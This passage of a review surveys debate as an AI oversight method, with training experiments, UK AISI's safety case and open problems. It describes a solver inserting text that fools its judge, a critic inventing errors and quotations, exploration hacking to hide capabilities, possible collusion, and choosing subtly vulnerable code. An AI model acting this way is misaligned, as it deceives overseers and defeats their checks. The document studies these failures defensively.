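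The equilibrium claim is about whether Alice could gain by lying when Bob plays his best reply, so testing it requires debaters who choose their own answers and have trained hard to win. Accuracy with a weak judge doesn't test it. If the honest side wins 80% of debates, the dishonest side may only have chosen its lies badly, and training might find a lie that wins 60% of the time. If the honest side wins only 55% but no lie can win more than 45%, the judge is unreliable, yet the rewards still favour honesty.

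### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first experiment that trained language models in prover-estimator debate. Alice and Bob debated whether a given answer to a multiple-choice question was correct. The questions came from the QuALITY benchmark and were about passages of several thousand words. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, but had separate weights. Much stronger commercial models acted as the judge at the bottom of the debate and decided by a majority of several checks.

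Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Bob learned at every iteration by adjusting his probabilities towards the judge's verdicts, while Alice learned by reinforcement learning at every fifth iteration. This schedule resembles the one Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend.

Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. A standard measure of how far her behaviour had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Runs with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed to show steady improvement, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations. Guan and Hou compare the outcome with what the theory assumes:

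| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bob's probabilities are well calibrated | His errors varied widely and did not consistently shrink |
| Alice splits claims in a stable way | Her sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| Each debater plays close to a best reply | Alice hardly changed, and her reward stayed near or below zero |
| The judge's verdicts are reliable | Rewards were only weakly related to correctness |

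The failures reinforced one another. The judge struggled to assess incoherent sub-claims, Bob learned little from the judge's noisy verdicts, and Alice got no clear signal from a poorly trained Bob about which of his mistakes to exploit.

Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the problem is a structural mismatch between the incentives and the way language models learn, and not simply a matter of scale. Alice received at most 20 updates in the main experiment and ended up close to where she began, so the runs can't show how longer training would have changed her. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Bob's estimates stayed near 50% even though he could read the passage. A model that can't judge simple claims about a text it can read is a poor test of a theorem about near-optimal play. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and the lack of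 any test with hidden flaws among their limitations.

The experiment also trained Bob differently from the protocol. It rewarded him for the accuracy of his probabilities, whereas the protocol gives him the negative of Alice's reward. He also learned from verdicts on individual sub-claims, which a real debate would supply only at the very end. He made little progress despite having more help than the protocol provides. Guan and Hou propose first making sure the judge's verdicts are stable, then training Bob alone until his estimates are good, and only then training Alice and Bob together.

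### Debate training with a capable model

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a much stronger model in a simpler game. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, Bob reads her solution and writes a critique, and a judge decides whether her final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class network plays both Alice and Bob. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training. Working alone, the judge solves about two thirds of the problems.

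The baseline is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the judge rewards Alice's solution without hearing from Bob. A third version of Alice, trained directly on the correct answers, serves as an upper benchmark. The other two versions could not use those answers.

| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone rewards Alice | 72.6% |
| Judge rewards Alice after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
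| Correct answers reward Alice | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. Kenton and colleagues attach more weight to what happened after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she had learned to fool the judge. She inserted comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, Alice's accuracy levelled off and stayed there. The difference matters in practice because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

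Bob did not become honest. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but later he rarely did. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had really skipped, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode it. He was rewarded for persuading the judge that Alice was wrong, and he learned to do that even when she was right.

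Brown-Cohen and Kenton, whose post about the experiment shares its title, consider this acceptable. As in the 2018 proposal, developers would keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's job is to attack that answer as hard as he can, even by lying. This aim is narrower than the 2018 hope and than UK AISI's requirement that both debaters be honest at equilibrium. The rules also help explain Bob's behaviour because they give him the last word. Nobody can refute his lies, so the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie doesn't apply.

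The narrower aim still fails if Bob's lies work too well. In preliminary runs with no length limit on his critiques, he exploited the judge's preference for longer text and won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop him from explaining a subtle error at length. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably fool the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

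They also tested a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. With this judge, adding a third turn in which Alice replied to Bob raised her accuracy close to its level with the stronger judge and Bob's critique alone. The content of the debates was less encouraging, because Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and Alice answered in capital letters.

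In another test, Alice was instructed to give wrong answers, but training returned her to roughly her usual peak accuracy. With the weaker judge, though, a Bob instructed to mislead kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The rewards corrected Alice's lies but not Bob's, because hers usually lost points and his gained them.

It may also be hard to train Bob directly to argue for the truth. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever it was. Bob improved only slowly. When Bob acted as the judge, he learned to classify the solutions accurately, so the difficulty lay in convincing the judge rather than in identifying the correct solutions.

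### Did training reach an equilibrium?

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the debaters, Alice and Bob, were still improving by playing versions from different stages of training against each other. If a later Alice beats the same Bob more often than an earlier Alice did, she is still learning. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and Bob about 25%. After that, their results against each other were fairly stable, with no clear rock-paper-scissors cycles.

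The comparison covered versions at most 5% of training apart. It can show that the two players had stopped overtaking each other, but it can't rule out a better strategy. If Bob has learned only to nitpick and Alice has learned only to withstand nitpicking, they will look stable even if an untried critique would expose a third of her mistakes.

This game also differs from the ones in the theorems. Alice doesn't split her solution into claims, and Bob gives no probabilities. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, so it may still need to solve the problem itself after Bob points out a real flaw. Kenton and colleagues note that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. Their result is good evidence that an opponent can make a fixed judge harder to fool, but it neither confirms nor refutes the equilibrium theorems.

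In a concurrent experiment, the two debaters diverged even more clearly. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Alice's accuracy rose, while Bob learned to win with spurious critiques. Both can happen because Alice's training responds to how much more often the judge accepts her correct solutions than her wrong ones. For example, if a harsh critique cuts the judge's chance of accepting a correct solution from 90% to 30%, and a wrong one from 40% to 10%, Alice loses most debates, but a correct solution is still 20 percentage points more likely to be accepted. If Bob became persuasive enough to bring both figures to zero, there would be no difference for Alice to learn from.

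Kenton and colleagues think the model in that experiment had too little left to learn, because it could already solve and judge most of the problems. Wells and colleagues had limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, perhaps to leave it room to improve.

It isn't settled whether Bob needs to train at all. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by drawing many solutions and critiques from a model and keeping those that scored best. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting for stronger critiques added little. But in Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. According to the equilibrium arguments, a fixed Bob will eventually fail because Alice can learn what he misses. Selecting from a model's existing answers may not put enough pressure on Alice to expose this failure.

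### From an equilibrium to a safe system

UK AISI's safety case sketch sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, working in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time and then sending out a paper. The developer must argue that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, that such equilibria are mostly honest, that the agent stays honest in use, and that its remaining errors can't cause serious harm.

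For the first of these claims to hold, some pair of debaters that a developer could afford to run must be close to an equilibrium, and training must have converged to a global equilibrium. At a global equilibrium, neither debater gains from any change to its weights, while at a local one this is true only of small changes. Experiments like Kenton and colleagues' can provide evidence of convergence, but training can converge to a local equilibrium, and the theorems require a global one.

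The last claim is necessary because the theorems allow some errors. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, at most 1% of its actions are wrong on average, and sabotaging a project would take 50 wrong actions. If the errors are spread evenly, each session will have about ten, far fewer than the 50 needed. But an agent could also average 1% by behaving perfectly in 99 sessions and doing everything wrong in the hundredth. UK AISI therefore adds continuous training during use, with debates about the agent's individual actions, and resets the datacentre between sessions so that the agent can't coordinate across them. A finished paper must also survive several separate debates.

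These measures are for settings where a few mistakes are tolerable. UK AISI says the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques, and three of its gaps directly concern whether the rewards produce honest and safe behaviour.

### Models that hold back

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model tries and that earns a high reward, so it can't reinforce a strategy the model never tries, however good it is. In exploration hacking, a debater deliberately avoids certain good moves during training so that training won't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a counterargument that it is trying to hide from people.

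Training can fail to reach the global equilibrium that the argument assumes. In the toy game, a Bob who always lets Alice's answer pass loses 1 every time she bluffs. Checking would be better for him, but if he checks only once in a billion games, a million games of training will almost certainly include no checks. Both debaters then appear to have converged, and Alice bluffs every time. The theorem about this game's equilibrium is still correct, but training never reached that equilibrium.

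Debate may be more exposed to the problem than simpler methods. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that weaker judges and longer debates both slowed the recovery of models that had started out underperforming. Another worry is that two copies of one network might hold back in the same way. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They plan to start with models that aren't yet misaligned enough to collude and train them before they become so.

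UK AISI responds by looking for an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, her earlier success probably didn't depend on Bob holding back. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model and use the best as a minimum for what the debater should have discovered. Other proposals use interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to predict whether more exploration would increase reward.

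The first idea comes closest to testing the definition of an equilibrium directly, but it needs a new Bob who does explore. If he is a further-trained copy of the old one, he may avoid the same arguments. UK AISI says nobody currently knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind, and expects them to require new methods for looking inside the models. It is optimistic about the approach partly because "has this model missed a large reward?" is a clearer question than "is this model scheming?". But a guarantee would be worth much less if the reward were wrong, since more exploration would find more ways to exploit it.

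### Judges who make the same mistake

The proofs of honesty assume that the judge's verdicts on the final claims are correct. Random mistakes do limited damage because a majority vote can correct them. If each person has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly and they answer independently, the majority of 101 people is right more than 99.99% of the time. But if 70% of people share the same misconception, asking more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

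If the judge makes systematic errors, debaters can win without being right. The game still has an equilibrium, but the best strategy at that equilibrium is to say what the judge wrongly believes. Debaters also tend to find such errors during training. For example, Bob's long critiques and emphatic language succeeded because the Gemini judge had a consistent weakness. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process counteracts it.

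*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that do safety research. Suppose reviewers catch 99% of the mistakes in a new model's work. Training then removes the kinds of mistake they catch, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly the kinds they miss. The original 99% is therefore a poor guide to how many of the trained model's mistakes they will catch. The paper also questions whether existing debate protocols can supervise such research, because they have no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

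Experiments with people may make human judges look better than they are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods of AI assistance had seemed to help human evaluators. They found that the evaluators probably benefited from knowledge the models lacked. That advantage will shrink as models improve, which is when supervision matters most.

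In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) formally separates the two kinds of error. He models people as a noisy oracle, as in doubly-efficient debate. The result of a debate is safe only if the full procedure that the debate speeds up would be safe with real people answering. The procedure can deal with noise by asking each question enough times, but it also has to withstand questions that people consistently get wrong.

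UK AISI's ideas for better protocols include reducing the burden by letting debaters block a limited number of questions on which they expect people to be biased. This could help an honest Alice whose argument would otherwise depend on a common misconception. The limit has to be chosen carefully, because a dishonest Bob could also block a question that would expose him. Wei Dai asked Irving how to set the level of error that the argument tolerates. That level is a fact about people, so it can't be derived from a theorem.

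UK AISI proposes estimating it with trial debates on questions that have known answers, but warns that the results may not carry over to other subjects. The agent it imagines avoids questions about values, where UK AISI expects human bias to be worse. The developer also has to show that the model standing in for human judges is accurate, since a capable model might misreport people's judgements on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. UK AISI expects getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case.

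### Harmful choices among correct answers

Even a fully honest equilibrium can allow harm, because many tasks have a large number of equally good solutions and a reward for correctness doesn't distinguish between them. *Unexploitable search*, by Pfau and Irving (2025), calls this the exploitable search problem.

Suppose a programming assistant can carry out each request in eight correct ways, one of which makes a later attack on the system slightly easier. Over 1,000 requests, an assistant choosing at random would produce the risky version about 125 times, while a misaligned one could produce it every time. Every program works as requested, so in a debate about whether a program is correct, Bob has no flaw to point out and Alice loses nothing.

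This doesn't affect the proofs of honesty, but it undermines the further assumption that a system is safe if nearly all its answers are correct. Counting errors doesn't help either, because there may be none. UK AISI acknowledges that debates about whether a research paper contains false claims could miss misleading framings and other choices that look innocent individually. Debating each action as the agent works and resetting the datacentre both reduce the risk somewhat.

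Pfau and Irving propose a different zero-sum game, in which a system at equilibrium doesn't use its free choices to serve a hidden purpose. This would extend the strategy behind debate by making harmful behaviour a losing move instead of relying on a person to recognise it. It would also face the difficulty that recurs in the experiments, since the result holds at equilibrium and training has to reach it. A direct test would take a model deliberately taught to write vulnerable code, train it in the game, and measure whether vulnerabilities become as rare in its code as in the code of a model without that habit.
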